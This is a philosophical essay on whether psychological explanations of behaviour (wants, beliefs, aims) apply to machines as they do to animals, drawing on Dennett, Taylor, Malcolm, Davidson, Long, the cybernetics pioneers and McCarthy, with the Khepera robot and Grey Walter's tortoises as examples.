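# Psychological and Physical Explanation of Behaviour, and Whether Psychological Words Apply to Machines

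## Two ways of explaining what an animal or a machine does

A psychological explanation of behaviour cites what the subject is aiming at and how its surroundings appear to it, while a physical explanation cites causes such as light, pressure, voltage or nerve impulses. People mostly explain animals' behaviour psychologically and machines' behaviour physically, also citing the machine's program if it has one. This generally works well, but philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about what justifies it, and in particular about whether words like "wants", "believes" and "fears" could be true of a robot. The disagreement now extends to language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, and to the assistants and agents that companies build on them.

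### A rat and a robot

A hungry rat crosses a room to a dish of food. A physical explanation might start with molecules drifting from the dish and binding to receptors in the rat's nose. The receptors trigger nerve impulses, which join others from the eyes, whiskers and gut. Impulses leaving the brain then make the leg muscles contract in an order that carries the rat across the floor. A full physical explanation would be enormous, and nobody has one. The psychological explanation takes one sentence: the rat wants food and smells it across the room.

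In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada used a real robot called Khepera, which has two driven wheels, measures 55 mm across and weighs 70 g. It moved about an arena of 40 by 45 cm. One corner had a tower of small lamps, and a black patch of floor under the tower represented a battery charger. The battery was also simulated, to save time. It ran down in about 20 seconds and recharged instantly when the robot crossed the black patch.

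The physical explanation of how Khepera steers to the lamp includes light falling on two sensors at the sides of its body, infrared light bouncing back from the walls, and currents turning two motors. A machine's behaviour can also be explained computationally, by its program and the data it processes, without mentioning aims or beliefs. Khepera's program receives twelve numbers: eight for nearness to walls, two for light, one for the brightness of the floor and one for the charge in the battery. Five intermediate units combine these numbers with their own earlier values, and two output units set the speeds of the wheels. The calculation repeats nearly three times a second.

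A genetic algorithm, rather than an engineer, set the weights in that calculation. It copied the better-scoring networks of each generation and altered the copies at random, for 240 generations over ten days. The score at each step was V(1 − i), where V is the average speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, so a network scored well by moving fast and keeping away from the walls. The formula does not include the charger, but a robot that recharged had longer to collect points.

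A psychological explanation of the same trip would be that Khepera was low on charge, wanted to recharge, and believed the charger was where the light was. Floreano and Mondada write in similar terms. They describe the robot as "planning" its route and its internal map as reflecting "the goals defined by the robot itself".

The psychological explanations of the rat's and the robot's behaviour both refer to a perceived environment, meaning the surroundings as they appear to the subject. The perceived environment may differ from the actual one, and most of what is distinctive about psychological explanation comes from that possible difference.

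### What aims and appearances add

Suppose somebody empties the dish overnight and the rat still goes to it in the morning. We can explain the trip by where the rat takes the food to be, but not by where the food is, since there is none. Physical causes can also explain the trip, through whatever traces earlier meals left in the brain, but a list of nerve impulses would not show that the trip was a mistake.

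In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a human case to make the point against behaviourists, who wanted laws connecting stimuli directly to responses. A man is trained to press the button under the longer of two displays. He is then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. Everyone expects him to press the button under the line that looks longer, but if the training had tied his response to actual length, the illusion would have no effect on him.

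Explaining behaviour by an aim also covers the different ways an animal may pursue it. If the rat's usual path is blocked, it may go round, climb over or dig. These movements use different muscles in a different order and have little in common physically except where they end. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If the bar is moved an inch farther away, a law about bodily motions predicts that the mouse will jab its nose into empty air, while an explanation by the mouse's aim predicts that it will take a fifth step. The example shows what each kind of explanation would have to predict, but Dennett did not run the experiment. It relies on what readers already expect of mice, so it needs support from experiments on real animals.

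Some of the best material on how far robots show the same features is over seventy years old. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* reconstructs the wheeled "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter was showing to the press by 1949. Each had one photocell, two valves and two relays, and drove towards moderate light but veered away from very bright light. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, the tortoises stayed near a lit charging hutch until their batteries ran low, then went in.

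In one trial Walter put a candle on the tortoise called Elsie so that a long photographic exposure would record its path. Elsie spent some time driving towards the reflection of its own candle in a polished fire-screen before it got to the real candle on the far side. Every part was working properly, since a photocell responds to reflected light as it does to any other. It is still natural to say that Elsie went for the wrong light. Philosophers disagree about whether the standard that makes it wrong belongs to Elsie or only to Walter.

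The tortoises also got past obstacles. When something pushed the shell, a switch closed and turned the two amplifying valves into an oscillator. The relays then opened and closed alternately about once a second, and the machine butted, turned and recoiled until it was clear, after which it went back to seeking light. Khepera did less well with obstacles. When Floreano and Mondada put small obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots never reached the charger regularly. Adding the obstacles later, to robots that could already find the charger, helped a little, but even after almost 1,000 hours the best robots reached it from very few starting positions.

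Khepera's response to its battery is more impressive. Floreano and Mondada started it from four places equally far from the charger. With a full battery it kept clear of the charger, and with a nearly empty one it drove straight there. A rat that has just eaten might likewise ignore the dish. When the researchers also switched off the lamps, the robot spent its last 18 steps driving in a circle. They thought it was likely trying to find a light. The circling could equally be the network's output when the battery reading is low and the light sensors provide nothing to correct its course by. A single test like this does not show which explanation is right.

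Walter's notes, which Holland prints, describe how a tortoise making for a light would push small objects aside and sometimes seemed to arrange them neatly against the wall. Walter thought this looked very sensible, but attributed it to interactions between simple reflexes. Anyone who explained it by a wish to tidy up would expect the tortoise to leave tidied objects alone, and nothing in the circuit would make it do so. Holland is similarly careful about crediting the tortoise with a short memory of the obstacle it has just met. He finds the photographed track consistent with such a memory but not clear evidence of one. On Walter's account of the circuit, only one more oscillation continues after the contact.

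### Dennett's three stances

Dennett sorts the ways of predicting a system into three "stances", and his main example is a computer that plays chess.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, describes it as understanding a system through the physical interactions of its parts. In principle one could predict a chess machine's move this way, by tracing the input energies through the machine until it prints a reply, but there are far too many variables to do this in practice. The physical stance is most useful when something breaks. During the ten days of Khepera's evolution, for example, the experimenters had to replace blown bulbs in the tower, a failure they could not have predicted by studying the network.

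Someone who takes the design stance ignores what the parts are made of and assumes that each does its job. A radio engineer takes this stance when reading a circuit diagram, as does anybody who expects a typewriter bell to ring near the margin. Dennett counts a computer's program as the impermanent part of its design, so computational explanations are design-stance explanations. Design-stance explanations can be coarse or detailed, since one can treat the chess computer as a set of strategy-generators, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches.

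Dennett says that the design stance relies on a notion of function that is relative to a purpose, so explaining a machine by its program rather than its beliefs still involves purposes, but leaves out the machine's own aims. In an evolved network, nobody assigns the parts their functions beforehand, so Floreano and Mondada had to find those functions afterwards by recording the five intermediate units while the robot drove about. One unit's activity stayed low for most of a run, then climbed once the battery reached a critical level and kept climbing until the robot arrived at the charger. Its activity also varied with the robot's position and heading, which led them to compare it loosely with place cells, the neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire only when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings.

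The intentional stance is Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One asks what it would be most rational for the system to do, given its goals, its constraints and its information about the current situation. That information can be false, so the prediction depends on the environment as the system perceives it. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without having studied mazes or the mouse's training.

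Each stance makes prediction easier by relying on an assumption that may fail. Design-stance predictions fail when a part breaks, and intentional-stance predictions also fail when the design is poor. Khepera missed the charger from a few starting positions and headings, usually by a few millimetres and at worst by 3 cm. Someone who reasoned that a robot low on charge will go and recharge would have got those runs wrong, while someone who patiently worked through the network with the right sensor readings might have predicted them correctly.

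Dennett treats the choice of stance as a practical one. A player may take the intentional stance towards the chess computer, its programmer the design stance and its repairman the physical stance, and the same person may switch between stances without contradiction. His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs to the computer explains and predicts what it does, not that it really has them. Philosophers have long disputed whether so permissive a rule is defensible.

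### Long's contrast, and the worry about distortion

Douglas Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, draws a sharper line between animals and machines. He writes that non-psychological factors explain the operations of machines: pressure, wavelengths of light and sound, temperature, the interactions of molecules, electrical currents, magnetic fields and computer programming. Explaining an animal's purposeful behaviour requires a different type of explanation, which refers to what that animal sees, hears, smells and feels and what it aims to do. He concludes that we should not expect to apply psychological language to machines readily and "without distortion".

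Programming looks a little out of place in that list next to magnetic fields, since Dennett would put it under the design stance and most of the rest under the physical stance. The difference hardly matters for Long's purpose, because descriptions of Khepera's network and of its motors both leave out what the robot perceives and wants.

Long grants that the movements of a human body also have a physical explanation, but he thinks the behaviour of a living creature should be explained differently. A complete physical explanation therefore cannot be what rules out psychological descriptions of the robot, since the rat presumably has one too. Long needs a further difference between them. In his view, the difference is that an animal is alive and its aims arise from its own needs as an organism, while a robot has no such needs or aims. The contrast between the two kinds of explanation does not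 establish this difference by itself.

The word "hungry" illustrates the worry about distortion. Suppose someone calls Khepera hungry when its battery is down to a tenth of full charge. Like a hungry rat, the robot has a low reserve, moves towards the source, and stops seeking it once the reserve is full. But hunger is presumably unpleasant for the rat and kills it if it goes on long enough. Neither is obviously true of Khepera, which merely stops collecting points when its battery is flat. A listener who assumes that everything true of the rat's hunger is true of the robot will believe something false, and a speaker who has only the similarities in mind means less by the word than usual and may not notice.

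### Three separate questions

Three disputes get confused here. The first is whether the two explanations compete, so that a complete account of the rat's nerves and muscles would leave nothing for its hunger to explain. The second is which systems warrant explanation by their aims and the environment they perceive. The third is whether people use "wants" literally, in the same sense as for a rat, when they say that a robot "wants" to recharge.

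Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open. Long accepts both physical and psychological explanations of human behaviour but rejects psychological explanations of what robots do. Dennett accepts explaining the chess computer's behaviour by beliefs and desires, but he does not mind whether its states are called beliefs or "belief-analogues", because the predictions are the same either way. One could also hold that Khepera has some minimal aim but that "wants" implies too much.

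Whether psychological and physical explanations compete is mostly a matter for philosophical argument, since both sides can accept every measurement of a rat's neurons and still disagree about whether those measurements make the psychological explanation redundant. Experiments are more useful for deciding which systems warrant explanation by aims. In an outcome devaluation test, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive and see whether the pressing drops at once, as it should if the rat was pressing to get something it wanted. Researchers can run similar tests on robots and language models by blocking a route or giving the system false information, though deciding how much flexibility is enough still takes argument. Studies of how people explain robots and chatbots record what speakers say and sometimes what they infer from it. These studies can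 reveal whether psychological words change meaning when applied to machines, but they cannot show that what the speakers say is true.

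## Arguments over whether physical and psychological explanations compete

In the 1960s Charles Taylor and Norman Malcolm concluded that if a rat's nerves and muscles could completely explain its trip to its dish, purposes would explain nothing, whether the rat's or our own. Their critics mostly replied that a complete physical explanation may well exist, but that the psychological explanation would still hold.

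### Taylor's account of explanation by purpose

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Taylor argued against behaviourism and gave animals a central place because they too have needs, desires and emotions. On his account, explaining behaviour by a purpose means saying that it occurs because the situation makes it necessary for a goal. If a barrier leaves only the left-hand passage open, a rat goes left because it must do so to reach the food. If the barrier is moved to the left-hand passage, the same goal explains why the rat goes right.

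Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, restates this as a generalisation about the animal: it performs any action that would bring it G, if it physically can. He adds that no real animal meets this standard. If the rat could get food only by lying down and standing up three times in quick succession, it would go hungry. The natural repair is to say that the animal does what it takes to be required for G, so the generalisation depends on the environment as the animal perceives it.

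Taylor held that an explanation by purpose singles out one outcome as what the system tends towards unless something interferes, whereas Newton's law of inertia singles out no direction of motion. He thought that if laws that single out no outcome covered everything an animal did, its goals would have no part in the explanation. Long reports in *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* that Taylor's example was a mechanical dog programmed to chase rabbits. The dog's machinery explains its movements without any mention of a purpose, so Taylor concluded that it does not really chase rabbits on purpose. He thought that if laws of this sort explained our behaviour too, our everyday words for action could not apply to us "without change of meaning".

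Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, quotes and adopts Taylor's argument that physical laws could not underlie and explain our purposes in the way that chemistry explains why dough rises. Part of what we mean by saying that someone intends to do something is that they will do it if nothing interferes, so the link between intention and action is not a regularity that could have failed to hold. Deeper laws can explain only regularities that could have failed. On this argument, a complete set of physical laws would have to replace explanation by purpose, because it could not support it.

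The physiologist Denis Noble objected in 1967 that Taylor seemed to need a gap in nature. If a rat goes left on Monday and right on Tuesday, something in its nervous system must differ between the two days, but Taylor's defence appeared to allow a difference in purpose without a physical difference. In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, Noble (2022) recalls that Taylor granted there could be no physical gap. Taylor replied that if we list an animal's actions (B1, B2, B3 and so on) beside the neural events that go with them (E1, E2, E3), the actions might show a pattern that explains what the animal is doing while the neural events show none.

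Noble answered that whether explanations by purpose are valid had then become a conceptual question rather than an empirical one. I think he was right, and his point weakens the original threat, because each movement could have a physical cause while only the purpose explained why the movements belonged together. D. H. Mellor also attacked the book in a 1968 note in *Mind*, accusing Taylor of two fallacies, and L. G. Holborow answered him there in 1970. Taylor returned to the subject in *How is mechanism conceivable?*, where he asked whether a neurophysiological account of behaviour has to be mechanist at all.

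### Malcolm's argument

Malcolm uses "mechanism" to mean the view that a neurophysiological theory could explain and predict every movement of our bodies except those caused by outside forces. His example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof.

1. The theory gives sufficient causes for all the man's movements on the ladder. Its laws link neural states to movements, and none of them mentions a desire, a belief or an aim.
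2. Given those causes, he would have moved up the ladder in exactly the same way if he had not wanted his hat.
3. One thing causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. So his wanting the hat did not cause his movements, and no desire or intention ever causes anybody's movements.
4. It is true by the meaning of the words that someone who wants a thing, and believes an action is required to get it, will perform the action unless something interferes. Brain science cannot refute this principle, but it could show that the principle never applies to anyone.
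5. If people had desires and beliefs and nothing interfered, the principle would apply and their desires would help to explain what they did. Step 3 rules that out.
6. Something cannot always be interfering. A man who wants to be across a river may be able to swim, be unafraid and not mind getting wet. Nor can neural causation count as a universal interference, since people would then have purposes that never affected what they did, and Malcolm finds that incoherent.
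7. So nobody has purposes, desires or intentions, and no one acts for a purpose.

Malcolm then argues that if we never acted for a purpose, there would be no intentional activities, even though people sometimes do things intentionally for no purpose, such as rocking in a chair. Intentional activities have parts, and we do the parts for the sake of the whole. A man painting a wall, for example, dips the brush in order to paint. Malcolm also thinks it highly plausible, though he cannot prove it for every case, that without purposes there would be no intentional behaviour of any kind.

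Assertion is intentional behaviour, so on Malcolm's argument nobody can assert mechanism if it is true, and anyone who did assert it would be a counterexample. Malcolm compares this with a man who says that he himself is unconscious. Other people can say without absurdity that he is unconscious, but nobody at all can consistently assert mechanism. If mechanism is true, nobody can say anything for a reason either, so nobody could hold mechanism on rational grounds.

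Malcolm does not conclude that mechanism is false. He allows that the universe might have contained only creatures whose movements a mechanistic theory explained completely. He also thinks scientists ought to be able to confirm such a theory, and he calls the resulting conflict a "harsh, and perhaps insoluble, antinomy".

The charge of self-refutation, the most striking part of the paper, depends entirely on the claim in step 2 that the man would have climbed anyway. If neural causes and intentions can both explain the same movement, someone can intentionally assert mechanism even though neurons cause the lip movements. Malcolm seems to have known this, as he admits in a postscript that he has not really proved that the two explanations exclude each other.

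### Whether the man would have climbed anyway

Alvin Goldman replied in 1969 that a desire can still be necessary for behaviour that has a sufficient neural cause. He agreed that a desire causes behaviour only if it was necessary for that behaviour, leaving aside cases where two causes would each have been enough. But natural laws may correlate desires with neural states. Suppose the man wants his hat when, and only when, his brain is in state N, and that N is sufficient to send him up the ladder. Had he not wanted the hat, his brain would not have been in state N, and he would have stayed on the ground.

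Step 2 seems plausible because we imagine the desire missing while everything in the brain stays the same. An example that Malcolm uses for another purpose shows why this is the wrong comparison. Going without food makes people hungry by causing a chemical condition in the tissues, and that condition is sufficient for hunger however it arises. It does not follow that someone who skipped lunch would have been just as hungry if they had eaten it, because the chemical condition would not have arisen.

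Malcolm anticipated replies of this type. If a desire is a brain state, he says, it ought to make sense to look for its location in the brain, and he thinks it does not. If a neural state merely produces both the intention and the movement, the connection between intention and movement becomes accidental. We could then imagine a world in which people always did what they intended not to do, which he regards as absurd.

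The second objection is better, but it assumes that we could match neural states to intentions without looking at what people do. Any state that reliably kept a man on the ground would be a poor candidate for the intention to climb. Because intending is conceptually linked to doing, we would use what people do to match neural states to intentions, so the absurd world could not arise.

Jaegwon Kim later reopened the dispute in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* with his idea of exclusion, that one event cannot have two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. The ladder case is puzzling if wanting the hat and being in state N are unrelated facts, each enough to get the man onto the roof. Goldman's reply works to the extent that the two facts are related.

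### Reasons as causes

Someone can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Suppose the man on the ladder also wants to check the roof for loose tiles, but goes up only for the hat. Either desire would make sense of the climb. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on is the one that caused the action.

Davidson also replied to the argument that intentions and actions are too closely linked in meaning to be cause and effect. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by its meaning, yet if that cause was a faulty wire, the wire really did start the fire. Whether one event caused another doesn't depend on how we describe them, so a link in meaning between the descriptions doesn't rule out causation. He later held that every mental event is also a physical event, so wanting the hat and the neural cause of the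 climb need not be two causes competing for one effect.

This has become the orthodox view. As Löhrer (2016) states it in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, an intentional action is behaviour that the agent's reasons cause "in the right way". The qualification is needed because reasons can also cause behaviour that isn't intentional. A man's intention to pull a trigger may make him so nervous that his hand shakes and the gun goes off, but he has not then carried out his intention. The right way has proved hard to define without mentioning intention again. Löhrer prefers a teleological account, on which a reason explanation cites the value the action aims at.

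A different worry is that a belief might cause an action, but not because it is a belief. *It Is What You Think* quotes Fred Dretske, who compares the belief to a brick that breaks a window. The brick may have been made in Hoboken, but that has nothing to do with why the window broke. If a belief acts on the muscles only through its electrical and chemical properties, what the belief is about might likewise have nothing to do with why the action happened.

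I think the comparison fails in one respect. A similar brick from another town would also have broken the window, but the man would not have climbed the ladder if he had believed that his hat had landed in the garden. A sceptic will answer that his brain would also have been different. That is true, but Goldman relied on this same correlation, and it is hard to see what more is needed to show that the belief made a difference.

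### Long's reply: what counts as a competing cause

Long has doubts about applying psychological language to machines, but he has also written one of the more detailed defences of the compatibility of mechanism and purpose. In it he defines a competing cause as one that could intelligibly have produced the effect instead of the actual cause. An electric motor, for example, competes with a man's hand as the cause of a door's opening. But an intention, considered as something with a content that a subject understands, could not make a muscle fibre contract, because muscle fibres understand nothing. The intention therefore does not compete with the nerve impulse that makes the fibre contract, and finding the nerve impulse does not rule out explaining the behaviour by the intention.

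Long holds that intentions explain what a person is doing and physiology explains how their body moves. This distinction alone would not satisfy Malcolm, who had considered the suggestion that the two explanations deal with different things and replied that they still conflict over whether a man climbing to get his hat would have climbed without wanting it. Long therefore adds a claim close to Goldman's, that the man's wanting his hat corresponds, at least on this occasion, to some complex configuration in his body, without which his legs would not have moved. This claim does not require a general law linking everyone's desire for a hat to one type of brain state, and Long doubts that such neat correlations exist.

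The two philosophers also disagree about an example of Malcolm's. A man turns a doorknob and the door opens, but a hidden electrical mechanism opens it, and turning the knob has no effect. We then have to say that the man did not open the door. If a second mechanism turned the knob, he did not turn the knob either. Malcolm asks why we should not also say that he did not move his hand, given that a neural mechanism moved it.

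Long answers that the man was ruled out in the first two cases because his movements had no causal connection with the mechanism, not because a mechanism was found. The nerves and brain that move his hand are his own, and nothing suggests that they work independently of what he wants. A closer parallel to the hidden motor would be a case in which somebody blocked the nerves to his finger and raised it by radio whenever he tried to raise it himself. He would then be wrong to believe that he was moving his finger.

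Some physiological findings, but not all, can therefore overturn a claim to have acted. When someone touches a hot stove, a spinal circuit like the one for the knee jerk starts pulling the hand back before the signal reaches the brain. The person is inclined to say that he jerked his hand away, but Long thinks the reflex counts against his having done it. Long also describes a patient of the physiologist José Delgado who turned his head and body as if searching for something when his brain was electrically stimulated. This happened six times over two days, and each time the patient offered an explanation such as "I am looking for my slippers". Delgado could not tell whether the patient was inventing reasons for a movement he had not made himself, or whether the current had produced a hallucination that gave him a reason to look.

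In skilled voluntary movement, by contrast, Long expects physiologists to find central processes that bring together memory, the senses and control of the limbs. A complete physical account that included such processes would be evidence that the person was in charge of what their body did. I find this the most useful idea in the exchange because it changes the question from whether there is a mechanism to what the mechanism is like.

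### An arm going up and an agent raising it

Wittgenstein asked what is left if I subtract the fact that my arm went up from the fact that I raised my arm. John Searle answered that an intention is left, and that it helps to cause the movement. Malcolm thinks this cannot be right for every action. He says that a driver who suddenly brakes formed no intention beforehand, and that the intention in the braking is part of what makes it an action, not a separate cause of it. Long doubts that any one mental ingredient makes a movement an action. He taps his pen while thinking, without obviously wanting or intending to, yet he readily says that he is moving it. He prefers to define actions by contrast with movements we disown, such as cramps, spasms and reflexes.

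Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, asks Wittgenstein's question about a robot: how does its raising its arm differ from its arm just going up? The arm may go up because a technician lifts it to check its alignment or a short circuit jerks it, just as a person's may go up because a doctor lifts it or a seizure jerks it. In neither case does the robot raise its arm, but it does when, say, it runs a program to flip a light switch. Because we draw much the same distinction for robots as for ourselves, Hauser thinks Searle must either credit robots with intentions or give up the idea that intention makes the difference.

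The wind also uproots trees, but nobody thinks it does so on purpose. Hauser therefore looks for a sign of purpose that distinguishes robots from the wind. An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. If I turn on a light and this alerts a prowler I didn't know about, I meant to turn on the light but not to alert the prowler, although I did both with one movement. Similarly, when Hauser's computer starts the printer to its east, it also sends electricity east. If he moved the printer to the other side, the computer would still start it but would send the current west. Starting the printer is the program's purpose, and the direction of the current is a side effect.

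This shows that machines have a counterpart to the difference between an arm's rising and its being raised, and that the counterpart depends on what is going on inside them. It does not settle whose purpose the program serves. A washing machine cleans clothes and warms the kitchen, but it is built only to clean clothes, and most people would say that this purpose belongs to the owner. Hauser goes further for robots, holding that they act voluntarily, as animals and small children do, even if they do not deliberate.

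Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why something behaves as it does from the reasons for which an agent acts. A robot's programming and surroundings always supply reasons why it behaves as it does. A reason for which an agent acts is a consideration the agent takes to favour the action. If I miss a lecture because I overslept, oversleeping is the reason why I missed it, but I did not miss it for that reason. If I go to the doctor because I keep oversleeping, oversleeping is a reason for which I go.

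The low battery was a reason why the Khepera robot went to its charger. To show that it was also a reason for which the robot went, one would have to show that the robot in some way took low charge to count in favour of going. But it is not obvious that a rat takes anything to count in favour of an action either, so this test may be too demanding for ordinary talk of what animals want.

### Explaining agents that do not reason

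In *Beyond persons* (2007), the philosopher Manuel de Pinedo-Garcia and the computer scientist Jason Noble (not the physiologist Denis Noble) defend a less demanding kind of explanation. They begin with a distinction that philosophers usually make about people. John drives to the supermarket because he wants milk and thinks the shop has some. That explanation is "personal", because it is about John. If he crashes on the way because of a mild stroke, the explanation is "subpersonal", because it is about parts of him. Subpersonal explanations also cover what enables him to drive when nothing goes wrong.

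De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble extend the distinction to animals that give no reasons, following the philosopher John McDowell, who wrote about a frog catching flies. A neuroscientist can trace signals from the frog's eye to its brain and tongue, but only the whole frog catches flies or sees them as food. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble call explanations of the whole creature in its surroundings "agent-level", and argue that we need them for artificial agents too.

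Their main example is a simulated agent built by Randall Beer. It slides left and right along a track while circles and diamonds fall towards it, and it has seven distance sensors, a network of five neurons and two motor outputs. Beer used simulated evolution to select networks that caught the circles and dodged the diamonds, and the best succeeded more than 97% of the time. He then worked out mathematically how the network, the body and the falling shapes affected one another. He found nothing inside the agent that stood for "circle" or "diamond", which made him doubt whether explanations of such behaviour need internal representations.

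De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble accept Beer's mathematics and the lack of internal representations, but they object to dropping the agent-level description as well. Beer's equations explain how the agent catches circles and avoids diamonds, but someone who had only the equations would find it very hard, perhaps impossible, to recognize that. The physical account therefore depends on the agent-level one to identify what it has to explain.

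The point is sound, but it gives less support than it may appear to for applying psychological words to machines. An accountant reading the code of a payroll program also needs to know that the program works out wages, but no one would say on that basis that the program wants people to be paid. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble themselves explain a move to the left by saying that the agent "was selected to catch circles" and that one is falling on that side. This explanation cites a function and a fact about the surroundings, but does not mention how things appear to the agent, as a psychological explanation would. They treat an evolutionary history as enough to make something an agent, leave open whether a thermostat could be one, and expect explanations of the personal kind to replace explanations by function as agents become more complex.

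Other philosophers have argued for several kinds of explanation by looking at the questions people ask. Hutto, in *The Reign of Prince Auto*, imagines two people out hunting, one of whom asks why a bird is doing something. The reply that processes in its brain are working its wing muscles may be correct, but it would sound like a joke. Noble quotes the philosopher Kathy Wilkes, who found it increasingly hard to think of a real case in which the two kinds of explanation compete to explain the same thing. However, the fact that people ask different questions does not prove that all the answers are true. We no longer ask what the thunder god wants, even though that is a different question from what causes lightning.

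### What this means for machines

A full physical explanation of Khepera's behaviour does not by itself show that the robot has no aims, since the behaviour of the rat, and of the person making the argument, presumably has such an explanation too. Anyone who thinks that rats and people have aims, and that their bodies obey physical laws throughout, needs another reason to deny that the robot has aims.

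One could reply that the physical explanation of a person will never be complete. Roderick Chisholm suggested that when someone is responsible for an action, at least one event in their brain is caused by the agent and not by any other event. Long objects that a physiologist would see such an event as uncaused. If many of our movements began that way, we would have less reason to think we controlled them. This reply would also make the case against robots depend on a gap in the physical causes of brain events that nobody has found.

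Khepera may still lack aims even if the argument from complete mechanism fails. Long accepts that a mechanical explanation of Taylor's mechanical dog does not prove that the dog lacks purposes, but he still thinks it lacks them because it is a device and not a subject of experience. The contrast between animals and machines has to rest on some difference of this kind, and several candidates remain.

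Whether a psychological explanation applies can depend on the form of the mechanism. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett points out that a single switch accounts for everything a thermostat does to keep a room near 68 degrees, so mentioning its goal adds nothing. His unity condition therefore allows explanation by goals only for behaviour that no single mechanism covers. It can also matter where control lies. Long discusses an oak tree whose rustling leaves form intelligible English sentences. If wires led from the tree to a concealed engineer, we would credit the engineer with the intelligence, but if the tree had its own senses, memory and central control, we would have reason to credit the tree. Khepera is roughly like the second tree in this respect, since its own network combines its sensor readings and steers its wheels.

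The source of the purpose might matter too. Floreano and Mondada chose the score that determined which of Khepera's networks survived, and Beer decided that circles were good for his agent, but nobody set the rat its goals. The machines' purposes would then be derived, though this argument would still need to explain why a purpose given by someone else could not become a machine's own. The remaining candidates concern what the subject is, rather than how it works or who made it. It might need to have experiences, as Long requires of the dog, or to be a living thing with its own needs.

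## Arguments about which systems warrant explanation by aims

If rats have aims and clocks do not, the difference may lie in how their movements are controlled. An early proposal of this kind came from research on anti-aircraft guns. Philosophers and computer scientists have since argued over many such proposals, often using the household thermostat as a test case because it is simple.

### Purpose as control by feedback

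During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow developed this idea into an account of purpose in both machines and animals.

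In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow begin with voluntary action. A person lifting a glass of water chooses to bring it to the mouth, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. They call behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation" in space or time with another object or event. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement has no final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. They classify a target-seeking torpedo, however, as purposeful in itself.

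The torpedo steers by negative feedback, using signals from the target to detect and reduce its error. Rosenblueth and colleagues use "teleological" only for behaviour that feedback corrects while it is going on. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any correction, so they class the strike as purposeful but not teleological. Feedback can also fail, as when a light-seeking machine overshoots on each turn and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass to their mouths.

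On this account, the present error causes the present correction. The account therefore avoids the traditional complaint that explaining things by goals requires causes that come after their effects. It fits a thermostat as well as a torpedo, because the gap between the temperature and the setting switches the heating on or off.

Richard Taylor (not the Charles Taylor who wrote about the purposes of animals) argues in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definitions are too broad. If behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, he points out, a still object behaves whenever things move around it. He adds that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some relation. A clockwork toy that runs down beside the sofa ends up in a definite relation to the sofa, but nobody thinks it was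 trying to get there. Feedback would exclude the toy, since it receives no signals from the sofa, so the definition depends almost entirely on feedback.

Taylor's more serious difficulty was how to identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. Suppose a thermostat hangs in a cold draught, so that it keeps its own sensor near the set temperature while the rest of the room gets far too hot. The owner, who wanted a comfortable room, says it has gone wrong. Yet the feedback loop is working perfectly, and nothing in it shows whether the goal was a certain temperature in the room or in the sensor.

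*Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor's criticism in the same 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, asked what important difference there would be between a driver chasing a man with a car to run him down and a car chasing him under the control of sensors. The example challenges anyone who denies that machines can have purposes, but it compares only one stretch of behaviour. If the man climbed a staircase, the driver could get out and follow him on foot, which the self-steering car could not do. Taylor's rejoinder, also in that issue, explained purpose by desire and belief. He took belief broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about the chair.

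### McCarthy's two standards

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

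McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion about whether the heating is on, and it does not believe that it believes anything. He grants that it need not understand the concept "too cold", since the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

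McCarthy also grants that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and says he chose the example partly to provoke. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. People who only ever counted single objects would not need numbers, but a good theory of numbers still includes one.

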